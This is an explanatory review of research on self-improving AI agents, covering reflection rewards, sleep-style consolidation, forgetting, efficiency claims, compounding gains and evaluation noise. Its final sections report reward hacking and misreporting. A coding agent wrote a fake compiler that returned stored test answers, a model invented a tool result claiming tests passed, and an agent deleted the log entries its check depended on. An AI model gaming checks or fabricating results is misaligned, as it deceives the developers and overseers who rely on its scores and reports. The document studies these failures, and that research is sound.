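RetroAgent, from the Shanghai AI Lab and others, also deals with attempts that fail without being worthless. After each attempt, the model looks back over the trajectory and estimates how much of the task it completed, as a score φ between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

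R = max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the highest average success rate that any earlier group of attempts reached on this task. If that rate is 0.25, a failed attempt that found the right product but chose the wrong size might have φ = 0.6 and earn 0.35. Once the agent has solved the task in 75% of a group's attempts, the same near miss earns nothing. Partial progress pays only while the agent is still bad at the task.

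The model also writes a lesson, which the system stores. For each task, half of the training attempts have lessons in the prompt. The retrieval rule favours lessons from similar tasks and lessons that have preceded successes, with a bonus for those rarely tried.

One variant leaves the model's reflection ability unchanged and shows the model a contrasting earlier attempt. The other trains the model to judge its attempts correctly while it learns to act. Both used GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives their success rates in per cent over three runs, alongside those of GiGPO, an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps.

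| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| RetroAgent, fixed reflection | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

Only part of this improvement comes from reflecting on past attempts. In WebShop, changing how GRPO added up the rewards of an attempt, without any reflection, raised GRPO's result from 66.9% to 74.7%, about half of the total gain. Adding partial-progress rewards then raised it to 79.7%, while adding lessons instead raised it to 78.6%. Lessons chosen only for their similarity to the task lowered the average to 70.1%, although the runs varied widely.

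The extra reward depends on the model's assessment of its own work. In the variant with fixed reflection, that assessment became less accurate as the agent improved. It stayed accurate when reflection was also trained, probably because the training compared the model's assessments with real outcomes.

### Google's sleep framework

The systems described so far train on attempts at a task. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how a language model can keep what it has just read. Its framework alternates between a wake phase, in which the model takes in text, and a sleep phase, in which it takes in nothing new.

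It builds on an earlier Google design whose memory blocks update at different rates. A fast block might update every 1,000 steps and the next one every 10,000. Each update of the fast block can erase what it held, so the first stage of sleep, *consolidation*, moves the contents on beforehand:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused parameters in the slower block.
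3. It trains only these new parameters, until the model with the update behaves like the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary parameters for reuse.

The old weights stay frozen during the third step, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite them. In the second stage, which the paper calls *dreaming*, the model writes practice texts about the new material. It sometimes routes its processing through a randomly chosen part of the network to mix unrelated knowledge. The system selects the most promising texts and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model earns a reward for writing that text.

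In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It scored 31.9% before learning, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the passage and 48.9% with the full framework. Most of the gain came from dreaming, without which the score was 35.7%. SEAL, an earlier method in which the model also writes its own training texts, reached 46.7%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% for GRPO. The framework also solved 80% of a set of visual puzzles, against 72.5% for SEAL, but the set contained just eight tasks. Other tests covered text classification, long documents and translation.

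None of these tests involves an agent practising in a simulated environment. The "dreams" are training texts, and nothing in them responds to an action. When Google published a blog post on the work on 27 October 2026, some readers took it to mean that the model was making itself smarter. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the method works within a fixed architecture and training rules set by people. According to the same article, Google has not announced a product based on the method or reported what a sleep cycle costs, and no outside group has replicated the results. Another paper titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, describes a different method, which periodically converts recent context into persistent weights and then clears it from the model's working memory.

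### Forgetting

A weight update that teaches a model one thing can damage other things it has learned, whereas deleting a note leaves the other notes intact. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines *catastrophic forgetting* as the loss of skill at old tasks when a model learns new ones. The sleep team demonstrated it with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not seen in training. Models that learned the languages one after the other from examples in the prompt lost most of the gains they had made when learning each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse in at least one of the languages. With three consolidation stages, the model kept nearly all of its single-language performance.

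Remedies fall into three groups, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. *Replay* mixes earlier data, or imitations of it, into the new training. *Regularisation* restrains changes to important weights. The best-known example, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, θᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The remaining approach adds capacity for new skills, as consolidation does. The sleep paper suggests building the spare parameters into the model from the start and activating them over time, so this capacity is finite in practice.

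All of these remedies require someone to know which of the model's abilities and habits are worth protecting. The main experiments on Early Experience, Experiential Reinforcement Learning and RetroAgent test the model on the tasks it practised, and sometimes on harder or unfamiliar versions of them. They don't test unrelated abilities or cautious habits that the model had before training, so they would miss any loss of these.

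### Narrowing variety

A model that trains on its own successes also tends to repeat them. Suppose it tries method A in half its attempts at a task and method B in the other half. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. If each cycle trains the model to reproduce its successes in the same proportions as they occurred, the odds of choosing A grow by a factor of 1.2 per cycle. The model chooses A 86% of the time after ten cycles and 97% after twenty.

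This looks like progress as long as A remains the better route. If the environment changes and A stops working, the agent has almost no recent attempts at B to learn from. Sutton's Dyna agents had a version of this problem when they kept to a familiar path and never found the new shortcut.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured the variety of attempts in WebShop with the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of attempt in a set. Failed attempts scored 1.89 before training and 1.71 after GRPO. RetroAgent with trained reflection scored 1.94 on failed attempts and 2.20 on successful ones, compared with GRPO's 1.85 on successful ones. Its rewards for new progress and its rarely used lessons seem to counteract the loss of variety. These differences are small, and each comes from a single training run, so they don't show what would happen if a model trained on its own output for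 many cycles.

Lessons can also make attempts less varied. Success averaged 72.9% when every attempt in a group received lessons, and 75.3% when only half did. The difference is within the variation between runs, but it is consistent with the Dream-RSI finding that shared advice pushed parallel searches towards the same ideas.

### Lessons that nobody can read or delete

Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming", but for a process in which a model corrects its written notes. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Claude model playing *Pokémon Red* had recorded a building as being on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west side. The model therefore treated the mountain as already crossed, and its character fell from the same ledge three times. Between sessions, the model compared its notes with the game log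 and corrected the entry. It then went back through the cave and reached the next city.

If training had put the same mistake into the weights, there would have been no entry to correct. Removing a single fact from a model's weights without damaging the rest is an open research problem, according to Search Engine Journal. Developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the mistake, but they lose everything it has learned since. They can also retrain from that copy and leave out the attempt that caused the mistake, provided they kept the records and can identify that attempt.

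Deleting a harmful lesson from an agent's notes may not remove the behaviour it taught. RetroAgent keeps its lessons in a readable file and also trains on the attempts those lessons influenced. When the researchers withheld the file in WebShop, the success rate fell only from 82.3% to 77.1% in one variant and from 78.9% to 76.8% in the other. They see this as a strength because the agent no longer depends on its notes.

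An agent whose weights keep changing is also harder to test. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says that people trust current systems partly because their weights are static, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that keeps learning could come to behave differently for different users, and testers would then learn less about the other copies from testing one.

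## How large the efficiency gains are and whether they compound

The largest efficiency gain in the Dream-RSI paper is 162-fold. Zheng and colleagues obtained a fast statistical program after 317 calls to their coding agent, each producing one attempt, while an earlier search system, SimpleTES, made 51,200. The program computes Lasso regularisation paths, which means it fits a model to data at a series of settings, from strict ones that leave out nearly every variable to looser ones that let more in.

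SimpleTES ran on gpt-oss-120b and Dream-RSI on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of changing the exploration policy. The Dream-RSI paper also reports a controlled run with the same model, evaluator and starting policy as Dream-RSI, in which the policy never changed. That run took 550 calls, and its program also had a lower average running time than the one reported for SimpleTES. Of the overall factor of 162, a factor of 93 therefore came with the model and the basic set-up, and the remaining factor of about 1.7 came from changing the exploration policy.

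The fixed policy uses its whole allowance of 110 calls in each of five cycles, so any policy that sometimes stops early will make fewer calls. The two searches are identical by design in the first cycle. In the other four, Dream-RSI made 207 calls and the fixed policy made 440.

Making fewer calls is more efficient only if the final programs are as good. The team tested them on six datasets not used in the search, and did the same for a second pair of searches with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table gives running times in milliseconds.

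| Dataset | Fixed policy, Pro | Dream-RSI, Pro | Fixed policy, Flash | Dream-RSI, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 | 19,550 | 14,616 | 13,873 | 12,923 |
| Gisette | 1,862 | 2,841 | 1,133 | 1,092 |
| DNA | 41.5 | 49.9 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Duke Breast | 28.4 | 32.5 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Leukemia | 26.1 | 30.2 | 24.1 | 21.0 |
| Colon | 14.5 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 12.2 |
| **Average** | 3,587 | 2,931 | 2,517 | 2,351 |
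| **Agent calls** | 550 | 317 | 3,200 | 1,879 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average running time fell by 18%, but RCV1 takes so much longer than the other datasets that it determines the average. Dream-RSI's program was slower than the fixed policy's on each of the other five datasets, and their mean running time rose from about 394 to 594 milliseconds. The paper acknowledges this. During the search, the evaluator scored programs using a geometric mean, which gives a 10% change the same weight on a fast dataset as on a slow one. By that measure, the Pro program is about 13% worse than the fixed policy's across the six datasets.

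The Flash result is better. Dream-RSI's program was faster on five of the six datasets and about 8% faster by geometric mean, again with 1.7 times fewer calls. All four programs beat the standard packages sklearn and glmnet on every dataset, so the search was productive even when the policy never changed.

Comparisons with SimpleTES's program are less reliable. Its reported average is 3,805 milliseconds, but the Dream-RSI team measured 8,318 when they tried to reproduce the result, perhaps because of different hardware. Based on the reported times, SimpleTES's program is faster than Dream-RSI's Pro program on the four smallest datasets.

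### Kernels, mathematics and harnesses

The team searched for faster versions of four kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, over nine cycles. On VGG16 and LayerNorm, Dream-RSI matched the fixed policy's final speed with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On ConvDiv and ConvMax, it used a comparable number of attempts, and its kernels ran 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast as the fixed policy's. These results are easier to interpret than the Lasso results because, for each kernel, either the speed or the number of attempts is about the same for both methods.

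The gains in mathematics were tiny. One of the three problems asks for a set of whole numbers that has many different sums and few different differences. The set {0, 1, 3} has six sums and seven differences. Most sets have more differences than sums, because 3 + 1 equals 1 + 3 but 3 − 1 does not equal 1 − 3. The score is

log(number of sums / size of set) / log(number of differences / size of set)

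which is about 0.82 for this set. Dream-RSI reached 1.145427 and the fixed policy 1.144047, while the best earlier result in the comparison was 1.143975. Both policies tied with the best known result for packing circles into a square, and the fixed policy was slightly ahead on the autocorrelation problem. An improvement in the third decimal place can matter to a mathematician who wants a record, but it says little about the value of a better exploration policy.

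In the last test, Dream-RSI searched for a better harness for Claude Opus 4.8, using Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the evaluator. Each harness attempted the benchmark's 89 command-line tasks twice. The score rose from 0.7247 to 0.8090, or from 129 to 144 successes in 178 runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, scored 0.75. Meta-Harness, another automated search method, reached 0.79, about three successes fewer than Dream-RSI.

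The team chose the harness by its score on these 89 tasks and reported its score on the same tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how much this can inflate a result. If 100 harnesses are equally good and their scores differ only by independent luck, the highest score will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above their true level. With a standard deviation of two points, chosen here for illustration, the search would report a gain of five points when there was none. The Dream-RSI search could try up to 144 harnesses. Its gain of 8.4 points is probably too large to be all luck, but its lead of three runs over Meta-Harness could easily be luck. Running both harnesses on new tasks would settle whether the lead is real.

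### How much a second search might differ

Chance affects every attempt, and one lucky idea early in a search can affect the rest of it. Each search has to be run several times to measure how much of the difference between two policies is luck. Zheng and colleagues appear to report only one search for each task and policy. Running each harness twice per task reduces the noise in that harness's score, but it doesn't show what another search would have found. Cost is a likely reason for not repeating the searches, since the team had already dropped the fixed-policy comparison for harnesses because it was too expensive.

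Most of the field has the same gap. Chen and colleagues audited 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 20 (22%) repeated the whole improvement process at least twice and tested each result, and 33 (37%) compared it with a method given the same budget. The audit lists Dream-RSI as having a matched-budget comparison but no repeated searches. An AI assistant made the entry on repeated searches, and no person checked it, though it agrees with the Dream-RSI paper. In the audit's random sample, which people did check, the share of studies with repeated runs was below 22%.

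Athanor, one study in the audit, retested its top candidates, and 19 of 23 had scored higher in their first test than they averaged in later ones. Dream-RSI's ratios of 1.4 to 2.4 are large enough to take seriously, but without repeated searches nobody can tell how much they would vary from one search to another.

### What a fair efficiency figure counts

Dream-RSI measures resource use by the number of calls to the coding agent. It labels this number "compute", but the calls are only one of the resources used.

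| Cost | Does the figure of 317 calls include it? |
|---|---|
| Calls to the coding agent | Yes |
| The first, broad search that supplies the records | Yes, as 110 of the calls |
| Tokens used in each call | No |
| Evaluator time | No |
| Offline practice, including rewriting the policy | No |
| People's time for setting up and checking | No |

Tokens matter because calls differ in size. The coding agent probably uses more tokens on a call late in the search than on an early one because it has more earlier proposals to read. This effect is larger for the fixed policy, which accumulates more proposals. Differences in call size also make the comparison with SimpleTES very uncertain, because a single request to a smaller model may use a small fraction of the compute of a session with a coding agent that reads hundreds of files.

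Writing the new policies uses the most compute in offline practice. The policy-development agent writes three versions after each search, or 12 over the four updates in the Lasso experiment. Dream-RSI saved 233 calls to the coding agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That saving would disappear only if writing each version took as much compute as about 19 of those calls, which seems unlikely, although the policy-development agent has long logs to read.

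Whether practice is worthwhile also depends on how many later tasks share the set-up cost:

tasks needed to break even = set-up cost / (cost of an ordinary search − cost of a search with the improved policy)

Suppose an ordinary search takes 500 calls, and each call costs $2 in tokens and $1 in evaluator time, for a total of $1,500. An improved policy needs only 300 calls, or $900, and so saves $600 per task. Developing that policy costs $2,700: $1,500 for a broad search that supplies the records, $300 for offline practice and $900 for a live trial. The company is therefore ahead from the fifth task onwards.

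The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the company needed the results of the broad search and the trial anyway, the only extra cost is the $300, which it recovers on the first task. If the improved policy makes the agent read more history and the tokens cost $3 per call, a search costs $1,200 and saves only $300. The trial also becomes more expensive, and the company needs ten tasks to break even. If it replaces its language model after eight tasks, it loses money unless the policy also works with the new model.

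In Dream-RSI, each search began with the same hand-written policy and used only records of its own task for practice. The savings therefore come from later cycles on the same task. The experiments don't test whether a policy learned on kernel tasks would save anything on a harness task.

METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, estimated the cost of human-made improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors spent roughly 16 hours per 1% of speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same task, starting from an already heavily optimised version, and they made only small contributions. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, but the estimate does include failed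 ideas, which reports of a successful search can easily leave out.

### Whether an improvement carries over to other tasks

The break-even calculation assumes that what the agent learned still helps on later tasks. SEAGym, a test environment that Zheng and colleagues built at Tsinghua University, measures whether it does. An agent goes through 80 practice tasks five times, updating itself after every 20 attempts. The tasks come from Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The researchers pick the best version of the agent using 35 separate tasks, then test it on 55 new tasks of the same kinds and on 80 questions from other subjects.

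The table compares three methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and gives changes in percentage points. AHE rewrites the harness, including its tools and the code that connects them. ACE adds entries to a written playbook. TF-GRPO compares groups of attempts at the same task and stores what it learns as text.

| Method | Tasks used to pick the version | New tasks, same kinds | New tasks, other subjects | Tokens per attempt |
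|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +17.1 | +9.1 | +6.3 | 1.46 million |
| ACE | +2.9 | +3.6 | +2.5 | 1.93 million |
| TF-GRPO | +17.1 | +3.6 | −2.5 | 2.33 million |

AHE and TF-GRPO look equally good on the tasks used to pick the version, but only AHE's advantage carried over well to other tasks. The task sets are small, so AHE's 9.1-point advantage is only five tasks out of 55, and its 6.3-point advantage is five out of 80. Presumably the same starting agent scored between 37.1% and 42.9% in four measurements on the 35 tasks, so differences of one or two tasks could be noise.

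AHE's success also depended on how often it updated. On new tasks of the same kinds, it gained 9.1 points when it updated after every 20 attempts and 1.8 points when it updated after every 40, but it lost 14.5 points at 10 attempts per update and 16.4 points at 80. SEAGym suggests that 10 attempts contain too little evidence for an update and that 80 are too many to analyse properly. A developer who tried only one of these settings could have concluded that the method works or that it does serious damage, depending on the setting.

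To measure retention, the researchers tested AHE again on the 80 practice tasks. The initial agent solved 34 and the final one solved 43, having learned to solve 13 tasks and lost the ability to solve four. After the fourth of the five passes, the agent solved only six tasks because an update had broken the code that builds messages to the model. The fifth pass repaired the code. An otherwise similar agent that practised only on exam questions improved for three passes, but its final version scored zero on every test. The reported gain would have been very different if practice had stopped at a different point.

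Changing the model can also cancel the gain. The harness that AHE developed with DeepSeek raised a GLM model's score by 7.3 points on new tasks of the same kinds, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The harness it developed with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score by 5.5 points and lowered GLM's by 7.3. Companies replace their models often, so the computation spent on practice may benefit fewer tasks than expected.

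At the token rates SEAGym reports, the 400 practice attempts in the main AHE run used about 584 million tokens, and the 20 updates used about 78 million. The attempts, which a replay simulator avoids, therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the tokens.

### When gains compound

An agent can keep improving without its gains compounding in the strong sense, where each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. The NanoGPT speedrun reached a 33-fold speedup through 82 improvements averaging only 4% each. Chen and colleagues treat steady gains and a growing ability to find them as separate claims that need separate evidence.

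A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose the first cycle adds 8 points and every later cycle adds r times as much as the one before. After n cycles the total gain is

8 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The total approaches a limit of 8 / (1 − r) if r is below 1, but grows by 8 points every cycle if r is 1.

| r | Total after 3 cycles | Total after 10 cycles | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
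| 0.5 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 21.7 | 52.1 | 80 |
| 1.0 | 24.0 | 80.0 | none |
| 1.2 | 29.1 | 207.7 | none |

An r of 0.9 and an r of 1.2 lead to very different long-term results, but after three cycles the totals differ by only about seven points. A short experiment with one search per method and a few points of noise can't distinguish between them.

Test scores are an awkward way to measure r because most can't exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink even if the agent's ability keeps growing. The length of each cycle also matters. If each cycle adds 0.8 times as much as the last but takes half as long, progress per day speeds up even though the total gain never exceeds 40 points. Improvement could therefore be accelerating shortly before it stops.

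Dream-RSI gives little reason to expect an r of 1 or more, because the agent that rewrites the policy never improves. The possible saving is also limited because some attempts are always necessary.

### What several cycles have produced

Results from ECG-RSI, which revises the process that produces its own training data, come close to a direct measurement of whether gains compound. According to the audit, its first three rounds added 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks. The second gain was 0.23 times the first, and the third was 0.13 times the second. Three of the seven benchmarks got worse in the last round. Over the same rounds, the error rate on the data that guided the updates fell from 39.63% to 21.33%, so anyone tracking only that rate would have had a more favorable view of the progress. DataFoundry, another system that improves training data, performed best after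 two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3.

An agent can keep getting better at improving itself even as its gains shrink. Chen and colleagues point out that the procedure for making improvements and the system it works on both change at the same time. A better procedure may therefore add less because the easy improvements are gone, while an unchanged one may add more because it has reached a system that happens to be easier to improve. To separate these effects, researchers can give the old and new procedures identical copies of a system and the same budget, then compare what they produce.

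Of the 26 studies in the audit that claim a better improvement procedure, only four compared the new procedure with the original by starting both from identical systems. In one of them, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the original procedure added 4.9 points to a system and the updated one added 7.2 to a copy of it. Another tested STOP, a program that rewrites its own improvement code. The rewritten version did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE², which was not among the 26, also started from identical systems and ran each procedure three times. It reports final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 and calls the result inconclusive.

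MetaRSI's result is the best evidence here that an improvement procedure can itself improve, but it covers only one comparison. For gains to compound, the advantage would have to keep growing over later updates, and the audit doesn't measure how often anyone has tested that.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change more of itself than Dream-RSI does. The system keeps a growing archive of programs. Each program has one part that does the task and another that modifies programs, and the second part can rewrite itself. When the task is coding, getting better at it also helps the agent edit its own code. Getting better at a task like reviewing papers helps less with that editing, so the researchers let the agent work on its editing directly. In their experiments, the agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance without being asked to.

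Agents that had practised on paper reviews and robotics then moved to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and were still good at producing better graders. Improvements also accumulated from one run to the next.

According to the audit, the transfer isn't a clean test, because both parts of the program moved to the new task together. A version of the paper dated 3 November, after the audit's cut-off, reports a separate test in which the part that modifies programs accounts for nearly all the benefit. This largely answers the objection, but Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They kept the underlying models and the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing which program to modify next.

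A broader survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), gives a similar picture. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers, dated 2024 to 2026, describe "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes what counts as better, is still limited by computing power, the need for reliable feedback, and models' tendency to degrade when they learn from their own output. The survey also finds that systems improve more when the evaluator is more reliable, on a scale that runs from a model's judgment of itself up to formal proof checkers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports a consistent result from a smaller sample, in which 69% of 45 systems improved themselves against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

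One person classified the papers in the survey, mostly with keyword rules. About three quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, too recently for others to have tested them. The survey also covers only published research, and AI companies may keep their most advanced work to themselves.

### Expectations of rapid acceleration

Some people expect very fast acceleration because of what is happening inside AI companies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI systems whose only aim is to make themselves smarter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from people writing all the code, to chatbots and coding agents, and towards systems that build their own successors. According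 to the July survey, Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, but that choosing which problems to work on still held the process back.

This mechanism differs from the one in Dream-RSI or ECG-RSI. A laboratory can improve the model, the training data and the computing hardware together, so we can't infer the r of the whole from the small r of one narrow system. But a larger workforce won't necessarily speed up progress proportionally, because a hundred thousand agents that share the same computers may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. The share of code written by AI is also little help in estimating r, because it doesn't measure how much faster the next model arrives.

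Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They start from the common observation that AI contributes to research on its own but picks only the low-hanging fruit. A robot with a short reach can fill baskets quickly and then run out of apples it can reach, so its early pace is a poor guide to its later pace unless its reach grows. The weak results of the AI models in the speedrun, where people had already made dozens of improvements, are consistent with this.

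Cunningham also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with eight other economists. In a note published by METR (2026), he and a co-author explain that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up by itself. The paper instead examines how strong the feedback is and whether it could support "self-sustaining acceleration", which depends on whether r stays high enough.

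The paper describes several ways in which an acceleration could stall. Data, computing power or experiments could run short, or AI systems could turn out to be good at improving algorithms but not at much else. The paper does not treat the evidence for any of these as overwhelming, and it says that a rapid and extended acceleration cannot be ruled out. It describes its own numerical estimates as very loose. The most uncertain quantity is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Much of the data needed to estimate it is inside the laboratories, and the paper lists figures that it asks them to publish.

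## How repeated practice can reward the wrong strategy

A practice cycle keeps whichever candidate scores highest, whether the candidate is a search policy, a prompt or an entire agent. Each score has two parts:

measured score = true quality + error

A candidate's score reflects both its quality and some error. The error includes luck in a particular run, requirements that the tests leave out, and mistakes by the evaluator. Nobody can separate quality from error during the search, so a candidate may win because it is good or because its score is too high.

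In the earlier example of 100 equally good harnesses, luck alone put the winner's score about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this overestimate is about 1.0 standard deviation for the best of 4, 1.5 for the best of 10 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. The value for 4 is only a rough guide to Dream-RSI's choice between its current policy and three rewrites, because the policies share code and run on the same stored trees, so their errors are not independent.

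Candidates usually differ in quality too. If quality and error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σₑ, the expected share of the winner's lead that comes from error is

σₑ² / (σ_q² + σₑ²)

If candidates' true ability and the noise in their scores both have a standard deviation of two points, the top scorer out of 100 will be about 7 points above the average candidate, but only half of that lead will reflect greater ability. Noise of this kind exaggerates progress, but on average it doesn't turn progress into decline.

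Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an error shared by every candidate does no harm because it leaves their ranking unchanged. The dangerous errors are large, rare and tied to particular behaviour. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the evaluator that guarantees a perfect score. A search of 10 candidates has a 1% chance of including one, a search of 100 about 10%, and a search of 1,000 about 63%. The search will then select that candidate, however badly it does the actual task. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in searches that keep the best of many trajectories. Simulated tests that use few resources let developers try far more candidates, which makes it more likely that one of them will trigger a fault in the evaluator.

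### When every update looks like progress

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series of updates to a program can raise its benchmark score while lowering its true score. The benchmark in the proof has a time limit for each task, while the true score counts every task the program would eventually solve.

For example, a program might start with the ability to solve 20 tasks, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each update makes it fast enough on one of those tasks and permanently breaks another. After ten updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 10, while the true score has fallen from 20 to 10. Each update raised the benchmark score without cheating, and the benchmark accurately counted the tasks solved within the time limit. A developer who needs answers within that limit might consider this an improvement. The proof shows that such a series of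 updates can exist, but not how often one occurs.

Experiments have produced similar curves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which researchers optimised a language model's output against one learned reward model and measured its quality with another. The second model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the first model's score kept rising. Both scores came from models, so people might have judged the output differently.

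*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs in which agents built on three leading models repeatedly revised a program. The agents could see their scores on public tests but not on a more realistic hidden evaluation. The public score improved without any gain on the hidden evaluation in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, a set of graphics-processor tasks, and 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm contests. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures count every gain that failed to carry over, whether or not the agent did anything a person would call cheating.

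### Luck, a faulty checker or a habit

A rise in practice scores without real improvement can have three causes. One of many versions of the agent may happen to suit the practice tasks. A version may exploit a fault in the checker, as the Doom controller exploited its learned simulator. Or the agent may have learned to look for faults, and will then also look for them where it has never practised. Each cause needs a different remedy, and three tests help to tell them apart. The table gives the results to expect in clear-cut cases.

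| Cause | New tasks, same checker | Same tasks, repaired checker | New environment with different faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance fit to the practice tasks | Most of the gain disappears | The gain remains | No more cheating than before practice |
| A fault in the checker | The gain remains | The gain disappears | No more cheating than before practice |
| A habit of seeking faults | The gain remains if the fault does | The agent looks for another fault | More cheating than before practice |

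To detect a habit, researchers also need a control agent given the same amount of training in an environment without the faults. Otherwise they might blame cheating for a change that any further training would have caused.

Someone may still have to read the agent's work, because a program can pass tests without doing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined the same features. In one search for a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept this fake compiler because it selected programs by their score on the visible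 tests.

A database program in the same study passed 100% of its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones, though it used no such trick. Each feature worked alone, but queries that combined features failed. Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking" in both cases, although they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much of what researchers in this area count as hacking is unfinished work that the visible tests didn't catch.

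### Gaming a score without retraining

Agents can exploit an evaluator even if their weights never change. Wahi credits two 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues with demonstrating this in models that keep refining their output in response to feedback in their prompts. ReasoningBank, ACE and Dream-RSI also feed the results of earlier attempts back to a model with fixed weights, so fixed weights alone don't prevent them from exploiting an evaluator.

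Wahi adds an example from a production system in which an automatic process revised a prompt and an AI judge scored the resulting explanations. One revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is one incident rather than a controlled experiment, but it shows that a large gain in score need not reflect better work. When a trick like this is stored in a prompt, it also affects every later answer produced with that prompt.

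*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports a case of practice rewarding the wrong strategy in an agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of its versions. In each round, it picks a version, favoring those with high scores and few descendants, and has that version write a new version of itself. The underlying language models stay the same.

In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a long conversation, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case, it made up a result showing that six software tests had passed, when nothing had run. The researchers scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2, based on whether its logs from three coding tasks contained invented calls and whether it had used real tools throughout.

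Over 150 rounds, one version of the agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Against its instructions, it had removed the log entries the check depended on. Anyone who chose the highest-scoring version would have deployed this one.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent. Gaming was more frequent when the agent could read the code, so hiding it helped but did not prevent this case. The perfect score came from a fault in the checker, and the agent would probably have scored perfectly on new tasks too. The experiment gives no evidence that this version of the agent had formed a habit of gaming, because the researchers did not test it in an environment with different faults.

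### Training that turns cheating into a habit

Training on past attempts can make cheating persist. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) describes an environment that separately checks whether a program passes its tests and whether its mathematics is correct. Models learned reward hacking during fine-tuning when as little as 1% of the examples contained it. Reinforcement learning then amplified the behaviour and spread it beyond the original type of task. An agent that trains on its own successes faces this risk because, when the checker misses a cheat, the attempt counts as a success and becomes training data.

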